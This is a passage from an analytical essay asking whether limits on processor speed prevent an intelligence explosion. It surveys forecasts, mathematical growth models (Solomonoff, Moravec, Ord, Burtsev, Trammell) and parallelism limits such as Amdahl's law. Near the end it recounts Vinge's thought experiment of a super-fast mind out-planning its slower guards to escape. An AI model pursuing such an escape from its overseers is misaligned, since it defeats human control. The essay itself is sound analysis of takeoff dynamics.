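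Loosemore and Goertzel's point about experiments doesn't depend on clock speed. They accepted that some physical processes, such as growing a silicon crystal, can't be rushed, but argued that a clever experimenter might get the same information from a smaller, quicker test. They added that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. This is reasonable evidence about today's laboratories, but it may not apply to one with a million automated researchers, where waiting for results could easily become the main delay.

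### Intelligence per joule and "peak AI"

The claim that slowing chips would hold back AI became more common in the late 2010s, when the slowdown of Moore's law was obvious and AI was improving quickly. The programmer David Crawshaw based the argument on energy in a short 2016 essay, *Limits of Superintelligence*. He assumed that machine intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, or more precisely to the number of times they switch. While Moore's law held, each joule of energy could power more switching every year. Crawshaw thought the law was probably over, so intelligence per joule was now fixed, apart from some large one-off gains from better software.

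He thought machine intelligence could still grow, but that its growth would now depend on industrial output. A superintelligence that grew without human help would therefore need to control mining, refining and manufacturing. He postponed his forecast for better-than-human AI from years to decades, and imagined it as a huge facility orbiting the Sun with terawatts of solar panels. For comparison, the world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average.

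Crawshaw's energy premise has turned out to be wrong. Operations per joule have improved by 30 to 40 percent a year for AI chips, or 14- to 29-fold over the ten years since he wrote. That gain came from hardware, so his allowance for better software doesn't cover it. He was closer to the truth about industry, since much of the growth in AI computing power now comes from building more chips and larger data centres. But people have been willing to build them, so a machine can benefit without controlling the factories.

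A year later, AIwire (2017) quoted Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, who argued that the laws of physics would prevent dystopian predictions about AI from coming true. He said that superintelligence would require computers to keep improving exponentially for another 23 years, and that researchers would also have to solve three huge problems in AI. If "exponentially" means doubling every two years, computers would improve by a factor of about 2,900 in 23 years. Training compute for the leading language models grew by that much in about five years, mostly through more chips and longer training runs, so the physics of a single chip was a poor predictor of how much computing power AI would get.

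Eric Holloway claimed in a 2019 article for Mind Matters that unlimited self-improving AI is impossible. He argued that the basic techniques of AI had hardly changed since the 1970s and that recent progress came mostly from more data and faster processing. He supported his claim with the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a set of data can't increase the information it contains about something you want to know. Holloway reasoned that an AI system therefore needs more data to learn more, so he saw throughput as the bottleneck. In his view, once processors stop improving, AI reaches a "peak" beyond which further investment is not worthwhile.

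The theorem is correct but doesn't support the conclusion, because it concerns only how much information the data contain, not how hard that information is to extract. For example, the product of two large primes contains complete information about both, yet finding them can take an enormous amount of work, and a better method can find them far faster from the same data. The rules of chess also determine the best move in every position. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only those rules and learned to beat the strongest chess programs by playing against itself.

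Holloway said the limit applies to AI only to the extent that its progress comes from Moore's law. He thought the peak might come soon, and quoted a 2016 report that Intel expected silicon transistors to shrink for only another five years. Transistors were still shrinking in 2025, and AI has improved greatly since 2019. He was partly right about the history of AI techniques. Language models still learn by backpropagation, the decades-old training method he described, but they use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

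### Limits in general

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a more general argument that doesn't depend on Moore's law. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, which he first presented in 2016, gives six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will run away. One is that any thinking machine must obey the universe's fundamental limits, such as the speed of light. Walsh conceded that the physical limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than the biological limits on a brain.

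Walsh therefore added limits that emerge from complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates that suggests humans can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh saw no reason to think humans are close to it, but little reason to think it is far above us. Such a limit is possible, but Dunbar's number describes primate brains, and nobody has identified a similar limit for machines.

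Walsh also argued, as Bremermann had, that even exponential improvement can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued against runaway intelligence, citing Bremermann, Lloyd, and Krauss and Starkman for limits that no future hardware could overcome. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), however, he answered Walsh's very similar case point by point. He still accepted that the limits exist, but replied that they may be too far away to affect how fast machine intelligence appears to grow. He also pointed out that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

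These replies are convincing, and Walsh had nearly conceded the one about physical limits. Yampolskiy also suggested that physical constants might change faster than intelligence improves, but this is much too speculative to add anything. Yampolskiy acknowledged that machines might run into limits, and he disagrees with Walsh mostly about how likely a runaway is. Walsh expected superhuman machine intelligence in 30 or 40 years, though he thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

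The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most careful recent case against runaway machine intelligence. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence and asks whether they could then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. Physical constraints are one of his five reasons for doubt. He expects any way of improving AI to meet obstacles eventually, like the heat, cost and atomic sizes that are slowing Moore's law. He says engineers may get around some of them, but growth will probably slow while they do. He doesn't claim that a singularity is physically impossible.

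Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a more serious challenge to runaway growth, because a bottleneck can slow growth long before machines reach any physical limit. If one-tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

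He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. This pattern resembles the logarithmic rule in Vinge's saturation scenario.

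However, the result depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Walsh had written more generally that exponential growth in intelligence looks linear on a logarithmic scale.

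Thorstad invited believers in the singularity to find a plausible measure that grows exponentially. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published one, based on how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so on this measure ability grew exponentially but more slowly than compute. Thorstad seems to be right that ability grows less than proportionally to compute, but wrong that it grows at best linearly over time.

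*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, responds to Thorstad and other recent sceptics. It presents evidence that strong growth in machine learning is plausible and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. The authors conclude that the singularity hypothesis still needs to be taken seriously, a weaker claim than saying a singularity will happen. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is so extraordinary that it needs extraordinary evidence, so the two sides disagree partly about who has the burden of proof.

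### How the predictions fared

Crawshaw and Holloway underestimated how much more computing AI would get without much better transistors, while Kurzweil overestimated how much a dollar would buy.

| Forecast | Prediction | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | The period hasn't ended |
| Vinge, 1993 | Hardware levels off if no singularity is coming | Early 2000s | Clock speed stalled because of heat; throughput kept growing |
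| Kurzweil, 2001 | A brain's worth of computing for 1,000 dollars | About 2023 | Too high by a factor of about 50 to 400 |
| Huebner, 2005 | Innovation per person at the level of the Dark Ages | 2024 | Depends on what counts as a major innovation |
| Moore, 2007 | Chips reach a fundamental limit | 2017 to 2022 | Cost per transistor stopped falling, but transistor counts still rise |
| Crawshaw, 2016 | Intelligence per joule stays fixed, apart from software gains | From about 2016 | Wrong; operations per joule rose 14- to 29-fold |
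| Walsh, 2016 | Superhuman AI, probably without a runaway | 2046 to 2056 | Open |
| Holloway, 2019 | AI stops improving or has ever smaller returns | "Perhaps soon" | AI kept improving |

Walsh did not say at what level intelligence would reach its limits, and Thorstad did not say when the slowdown he expects would begin. Continued progress in AI can make their arguments look less relevant but can't refute them, because the limits or the slowdown could still come later.

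## What does a speed limit do to the mathematics of self-improvement?

Since 1985, several writers have described self-improvement with equations, so we can add a speed limit and work out what changes. A speed limit rules out infinite growth, but it stops growth completely only if nothing but speed improves. Otherwise growth continues at a limited pace until something else stops it.

### Cheaper researchers and faster ones

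In a speed explosion, each doubling of processor speed takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers traced this idea to Solomonoff, but in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) wrote about AI researchers that get cheaper, so the same money buys more of them.

He let c be the size of the computer science community, including AI systems, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the amount spent on AI researchers each year, and A is a constant:

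dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, the community grows faster when there is more money or when computing is cheaper. In the second, the percentage growth of x is proportional to the number of researchers. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, so Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or 0.17 per year. Once AI systems have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years instead. The two equations combine into one:

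dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any R above zero. If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have, and the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff estimated that by about 2025, ten thousand machines with the computing power of a brain would cost 100 million dollars. Spending a tenth of that each year, ten million dollars, would then make the community infinite in 11 years.

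He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, not as a forecast, but he thought the research community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He wrote that the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially.

If x, the computing power a dollar buys, reached a ceiling, dc/dt would be constant, and the community would grow by the same number of researchers each year for as long as the money lasted. But a limit on processor speed doesn't necessarily limit x. Nvidia's chips, for example, now offer far more performance per dollar than they used to, with little change in clock speed.

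The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled computer speed directly in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing power, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to V, V becomes infinite in a finite time.

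Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often replace old ones or weaken their effect. Under weaker assumptions, he found that V = W gives only exponential growth, while V = W² makes growth infinite again. He got W² by assuming that knowledge makes each computer proportionally faster and computers proportionally more numerous. A cap on the speed of each computer would remove one of those two factors. Total computing power would then be proportional to W and would still grow exponentially, but it would never become infinite, so a speed limit does prevent the singularity in this version of the model.

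Hal Finney objected on an online discussion list in 1999 that the growth of knowledge was unlikely to stay proportional to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Solomonoff had guessed the opposite in an afterthought to his paper, though neither he nor Finney offered measurements. He thought a machine n times as large would produce much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than human scientists can.

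### When growth becomes infinite

Most recent models use a more general equation, which the philosopher Toby Ord examined in August 2026. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of an AI system's capability, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

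To see why, let k and the starting value of A both be 1. If r is 1, A doubles every 0.69 units of time. If r is 2, the first doubling takes half a unit, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. For any r above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that if r is 1 + 1/n, the singularity comes at time n, which is time 10 for an r of 1.1 and time 100 for an r of 1.01.

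For AI research, Ord derives r from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. In this version A is the efficiency of AI software, and a fixed stock of computers runs all the researchers, so doubling A doubles the research workforce. Then

r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes infinite if λ is greater than β. No processor has to get faster for this to happen, since the hardware stays the same throughout. Whether λ really is greater than β is a matter for measurement.

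Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. He credits Kurzweil with an example from a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec:

dA/dt = kA log A

This equation could describe a community of A researchers who each contribute in proportion to the logarithm of the community's size, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. The solution is the starting value A₀ raised to the power e^(kt). If A₀ is 10 and k is 1, A reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but A remains finite at all times. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity.

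Ord gives a test that covers all these cases. If A grows at rate f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity exists if this integral is finite and f(A) never falls to zero. The integral is 1/A₀ for f(A) = A², but infinite for f(A) = A and f(A) = A log A.

Growth can also be much slower than exponential. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten considered a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time T would be roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear. He thought this plausible because chess programs had gained rating points at a steady rate for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. The logarithmic scale of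 chess ratings weakens this evidence, as it does Thorstad's similar figures. But if Felten's equation is right, there will be no explosion even with unlimited processor speed.

### Generation time

All these equations assume that each gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to design, build and test a better system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and compares it to the delay between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away. Each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

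With a fixed generation time, a singularity is impossible. Suppose that each round adds A² to A, starting from 1. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A remains finite at any date because only a finite number of rounds have passed, and each adds a finite amount. If each round takes a year, A is about 3.3 million after five years, whereas under the continuous equation dA/dt = A² it would reach infinity after one year.

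If the generation time shrinks, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord proves that when A grows in rounds, it has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁, T₂, T₃, … have a finite sum.
2. A grows without any upper bound as the rounds continue.

The proof is short. If the sum of the generation times is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and they can't add up to an infinite gain. If A has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that bound. If the sum is finite and A has no upper bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

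Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord gives the example of a system whose capability is multiplied by 2^A in each round, while its nth round takes time 1/n. It has no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. If the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if that round adds only 1/n to capability, because the total time is then finite and the gains still add up to infinity.

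The same theorem shows how fast hardware would have to improve to keep the total time finite. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth-generation machine is n² times as fast as the first. All the rounds together take 3.3 years. If the machine is only n times as fast, the first thousand rounds take 15 years, the first million take 29, and the total grows without limit.

Any minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. If every round takes at least a day, at most about 3,650 rounds fit in a decade, and 3,650 finite gains add up to a finite gain. A limit on processor speed imposes such a minimum, because every round includes at least one step of computation. So Premise 2 of the argument from processor speed does imply that machine intelligence won't become infinite in a finite time, however high the limit is.

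This conclusion is weak, however, because if each of those 3,650 rounds improved capability by 10 percent, capability would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵¹ over the decade. Growth would stop long before that, but for some reason other than the minimum generation time.

### A cap at 16 times the starting speed

The effect is easier to see with a lower cap. Suppose processors can never run more than 16 times as fast as they do at the start. Each round doubles their speed until they reach the cap, so the first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. Speed reaches the cap after 45 months, three months before it would have become infinite without one. Every later round takes 24/16 = 1.5 months.

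If capability is simply speed, growth stops at this point, with the machines 16 times as capable as at the start. But suppose the machines can also improve their algorithms once in each 1.5-month round. Growth after the cap is then exponential if each improvement multiplies capability by 1.1, and linear if each adds a fixed amount, say 10 percent of the capability the machines had at the cap.

| Time since the cap | Rounds completed | Speed only | Each round adds 10% of the level at the cap | Each round multiplies capability by 1.1 |
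|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 40 | 1 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 years | 80 | 1 | 9 | About 2,000 |

All three systems have the same speed cap, and after ten years their capabilities differ by a factor of up to 2,000. The machines also keep the 16-fold increase in speed they gained before the cap. At the original speed, the 80 rounds would have taken 160 years instead of ten. Ord also warns that this sort of speedup could be dangerous. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

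The example assumes that faster processors shorten every part of a round. If three of the original 24 months instead go to manufacturing, which faster processors don't speed up, a round at the cap takes 21/16 + 3 ≈ 4.3 months, and exponential growth falls from 114 percent a year to about 30 percent. Raising the cap would hardly help, since a round would take at least three months even with infinitely fast processors.

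It also assumes that the gains don't shrink. If the improvements after the cap were 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, capability would level off about 21 percent above where it was at the cap. Faster processors would only get the machines there sooner.

### Limits on the rate and limits on the level

A limit on the level of capability is a value it can never exceed, while a limit on the rate restricts only how fast it can rise. According to Ord, the curve of capability over time flattens out under a limit on the level, approaches a sloping straight line under a limit on the increase per year, and approaches an exponential under a limit on percentage growth.

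Processor speed is a rate, and a machine with a speed limit can keep running and improving for years. The objection from processor speed is that a limit on this rate also limits the level of intelligence. That follows only if intelligence is just speed, or if the gains from each round of improvement shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and neither condition is a fact about processors.

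The speed of light similarly limits resources. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that the volume of space a civilisation can reach in time t grows at most as t³, so anything that needs a constant supply of matter or energy for each unit can eventually grow no faster. Growth would be far slower than exponential but wouldn't have to stop. Sandberg thought it less obvious that knowledge depends on resources in this way. But if there are only finitely many useful facts to discover, knowledge would follow an S-curve and level off.

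Ord expects real growth to reach a limit on the level eventually, and he lists several possible causes:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- The energy and matter within reach may run out.
- Silicon chips or neural networks may reach the best performance possible for their kind, which could be far below what another technology would allow.
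- The available training data may lack information that some skills need.

Weaknesses in the first system could also stall progress before it reaches any of these limits. Processor speed matters mainly for silicon chips, and it is only one measure of their performance.

He finds it likely that growth would reach a minimum generation time before it reached a limit on the level. In that case, an intelligence explosion would go through these phases:

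0. Human researchers make all the progress, and capability grows exponentially at the rate they can sustain.
1. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises. Growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
3. Capability approaches its limit and levels off.

In the example with a cap at 16, phase 1 lasts the first 45 months. The third column of the table shows a system that goes straight to the plateau of phase 3, and the last column shows one in phase 2. A speed limit helps determine when phase 1 ends and how steep phase 2 is, but it doesn't determine the height of the plateau, which premise 4 depends on.

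Because growth will end somewhere, some economists have rejected equations that lead to infinity. Sandberg cites a paper that accepts a model of knowledge as plausible only if it never reaches infinity at a finite date. He replies that a model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful, and that one with a singularity can describe growth accurately until some factor it omits takes over. This is reasonable, since people use exponential models of population even though those can't hold forever either. Ord adds that a model accurate for only a short time might still cover many orders of magnitude of growth in capability.

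### How recent models include hardware

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, published a model in September 2026 that includes physical capacity explicitly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, begins with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. For example, if a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R_AI is 0.75, so a small gain leads to smaller and smaller gains in later development cycles. If R_AI is above 1, each gain leads to larger ones.

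The length of a development cycle limits how fast this amplification can happen. If a gain takes time τ to make research more productive, its effects can't grow at a rate above ln(R_AI)/τ, no matter how much research is done. With R_AI = 2 and a six-month cycle, the effects can at most double every six months. Burtsev's equations differ from Ord's, but in them a minimum generation time also limits the growth rate.

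Burtsev also assumes a limit X on capability. As capability approaches X, progress becomes so hard that R_AI falls towards zero and amplification always ends. But the existence of a limit doesn't show that machines would approach it slowly. Burtsev places human-level general intelligence at 50 percent of X and superintelligence at 80 percent. Without feedback from AI to AI research, getting from the first to the second takes 72 years in his baseline. With the strongest feedback he tries, it takes less than six months.

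In his model, people can deploy a system at capability level x only once there are enough chips, power and cooling to supply the compute it needs. He defines headroom as the capacity available on the date when software alone would reach human level, divided by the capacity that a human-level system needs. For illustration, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI and that capacity grows by about 28 percent a year. In the scenario he uses, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

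With a headroom of 8, hardware never causes a delay. With a headroom of 2, hardware becomes the limiting factor partway between human-level AI and superintelligence. By his formulas, enough capacity for superintelligence would exist about 15.6 years after human-level AI, a delay of nearly four years. With a headroom of 0.75, human-level AI arrives about a year late and superintelligence nearly eight years late. In all three cases, R_AI at a given level of capability is the same as with unlimited hardware.

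The model assumes that last result rather than deriving it from evidence. AI research uses a lot of compute for experiments, so a shortage could also slow research. Burtsev acknowledges that compute can affect a, χ and τ, but leaves those effects out to study deployment separately. His model shows how a hardware limit could delay an intelligence explosion without changing the feedback behind it, but it can't show that real hardware limits work this way.

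In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) apply the limit to the research itself. They use a facility's power, cooling and memory bandwidth, together with the Landauer limit, to derive upper bounds on how fast capability can improve, and work out when these bounds alone rule out runaway growth. For example, if a fixed power supply limits the daily gain in capability to a fixed amount, capability grows at most linearly.

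But they define a runaway as capability, or its growth rate, becoming infinite at a finite date. By that definition, a system whose capability doubles every month is not running away. Someone could use their conditions to prove that a facility will never produce infinite intelligence and still not know whether it will produce machines far more capable than people.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out that processor speed itself could matter because training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. Faster chips would shorten each experiment, whereas more compute just lets researchers run more experiments at once. A million automated researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work.

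Standard growth models assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can be useful at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says there is little research on how fast the ceiling rises. A cap on chip speed would remove one way of raising it.

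### What the models can't show

These models all treat capability as a single number, and the choice of number affects the result. Suppose a system's reliability rises from 99 percent to 99.9 percent and then to 100 percent. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 and then to infinity. By that measure, the system has passed through a singularity, although it has only stopped making a certain kind of mistake. Ord warns that METR's measure, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, could become infinite in much the same way without the system being as intelligent as a human.

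Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how close a system's errors on a set of benchmarks are to the lowest possible level. If that level is known exactly, their measure has a maximum, so it can't become infinite under any growth equation.

Taking a logarithm, as chess ratings do, causes less trouble. It can make exponential growth look linear, but if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm. Switching a model from one to the other therefore can't create or remove a singularity.

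Past growth can't settle whether a singularity is coming either, because Ord's conditions depend on the whole future course of growth. If monthly growth were 10 percent, then 20, then 30, and kept rising at that pace, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year but remain finite at every later date, even though the early growth might look like the start of a singularity. Near the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't, a tiny difference in the equation determines which occurs, and measurements of AI capability are far too rough to detect that difference.

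The most important parameters have no reliable values. Burtsev says that no direct measurements yet exist for his a, χ and σ. He chose values that would produce different kinds of growth, so his dates are not forecasts. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for training. That would help, but to estimate the effect of a speed limit, researchers would also need to know how much of each round is computation that only faster processors could shorten. None of these models includes an estimate of that share.

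## Does intelligence depend on speed, or can many slow processors do the same work?

The human brain is intelligent even though its parts are slow. Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about two billion times. The brain makes up for this with about 100 billion neurons that work at the same time. But some work can't be divided like this, and serial speed determines how soon a machine can finish it.

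### The hundred-step rule

The computer scientist Jerome Feldman used the slowness of neurons to argue that the brain must be highly parallel. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, noted that intelligent activity takes few steps in a row. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, put the number at about 100. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If a neuron takes five milliseconds to respond to its inputs, only 100 responses can follow one another in that time. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general.

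Feldman and colleagues also inferred from this "hundred-step rule" that the brain's critical information must be in the connections between neurons, because a neuron can send only a few bits per step, too few for a complicated description. Each neuron can connect to thousands of others, whereas a component on an ordinary chip of the time rarely fed more than six.

However, adding processors can't replace every sequential step. More than a million cells carry signals from each eye. A method of seeing that needed a separate neuron for each pair of those cells would use about 10¹² neurons, ten times as many as the brain has.

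Today's neural networks nearly fit the rule. A large language model with 100 layers does only about 200 large matrix multiplications in a row to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The rest of the work runs in parallel.

The rule applies only to quick tasks. At five milliseconds per step, an hour of thought allows 720,000 steps, and some problems take people years. The brain shows that slow parts are enough for human-level intelligence, but we can't infer from it whether they are enough for something far beyond that. It does refute the simplest form of premise 1, in which intelligence comes from fast switches, since any neuron is thousands of times slower than the 740-kilohertz clock of even Intel's first microprocessor.

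### What speed alone buys

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could surpass ours. A mind with "weak superhumanity" thinks as people do, only much faster. A mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ in the quality of its thought, a difference he found hard to describe. To show that speed can't produce it, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would lead to any human insight.

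Walsh argued that greater speed does not necessarily bring greater intelligence, so it need not lead to runaway growth. Silicon is much faster than brain tissue, but a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh accepted that faster computers help researchers build AI by letting them train it more quickly and on more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience, and he doubted that a faster processor could replace it.

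The dog example is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but it doesn't support the objection based on processor speed. If speed isn't what separates people from dogs, a limit on speed doesn't obviously stop machines from surpassing people. A critic could still claim that speed is necessary, though not sufficient, but would need a separate argument for that.

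Walsh's point about experience is weaker for machines that can practise. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Most of that advantage came from having 5,000 chips play games in parallel.

Chalmers assumes that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence, so he treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as separate. He also credits Solomonoff with the idea of a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial researchers that doesn't require faster or more intelligent machines.

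In practice, speed and intelligence are hard to separate. A chess program with ten times as long to search usually finds a better move, so under a time limit the faster machine looks like the better player. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that many AI methods give better answers with more computing power, though some level off below the best possible answer. He asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers more slowly, and he finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

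Hutter also asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world and considers what happens when extra computing power speeds up different parts of it.

| What the extra computing power does | For the programs inside | For people outside |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the whole simulated world | Nothing changes, except that the outside world seems to slow down | The society soon moves too fast to follow |
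| Speeds up one program but not its surroundings | It can think longer about each observation, but learns less per hour of its own time | Its decisions improve, perhaps up to a limit |
| Speeds up the surroundings but not the program | It gets more information per decision and has less time to think it over | Its decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned |
| Adds more programs at the same speed | No individual becomes more intelligent | The society may invent things faster |

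In the first case there is a speed explosion, but nobody inside experiences an intelligence explosion. People outside could, at least for a while, record events and replay them in slow motion. If they could then understand what they saw, the programs would have only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity.

A limit on processor speed leaves only the last case open. Hutter calls an explosion outward when machines turn more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency, and inward when they make a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently. He considers the outward kind more dangerous because people would have to compete with the machines for resources. But he isn't sure that a larger society of programs would be more intelligent as a whole. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, yet groups of people don't clearly make better decisions as they grow.

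Even if speed never improves the quality of thought, a fast mind of human quality would be formidable. At a thousand times human speed, it could do the thinking of a 40-year career in about 15 days. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year of planning in 32 seconds of the guards' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of years by its own clock.

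But the outside world would slow it down. To a mind running a thousand times as fast as ours, an experiment that takes a day would seem to take almost three years. This is Hutter's second case, in which the program has plenty of time but little new to think about. Extra speed would therefore help most in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its own results, and least in fields such as medicine, where it must wait for patients to respond to treatment.

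### When more processors stop helping

One fast processor can always do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is possible only if the work can be divided.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 how much this matters. If p is the share of a job that can be split among N processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

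Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be split among several processors. With 100 processors, the 95 hours shrink to 0.95, but the other five remain, so the job takes 5.95 hours. Even with unlimited processors it would take five hours, so adding processors can never make the job run more than 20 times as fast.

| Processors | Speed-up | Speed-up if every processor is also twice as fast |
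|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 39.3 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 40 |

Faster processors raise the maximum itself. More cores helped manufacturers after clock speed stalled, but they don't shorten the serial part of a job. This is the strongest argument for premise 3.

However, the law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems, and that the serial part often hardly grows. If the 95 hours of divisible work become 95,000 and the serial part stays at five hours, 1,000 processors finish in 100 hours what would take one processor 95,005, a speed-up of about 950. AI developers have used their hardware in a similar way, training larger models on more data instead of training the same model ever faster.

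Three kinds of steps in neural networks have to run in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, and each training step adjusts the model that the previous step produced.

### One token at a time

A language model can read a long text quickly because all the tokens already exist and it can process them together. It writes more slowly because it has to choose each token before it can work on the next. The newsletter article *Cerebras* (2026) identifies memory as the bottleneck, because the processor must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) again for every token.

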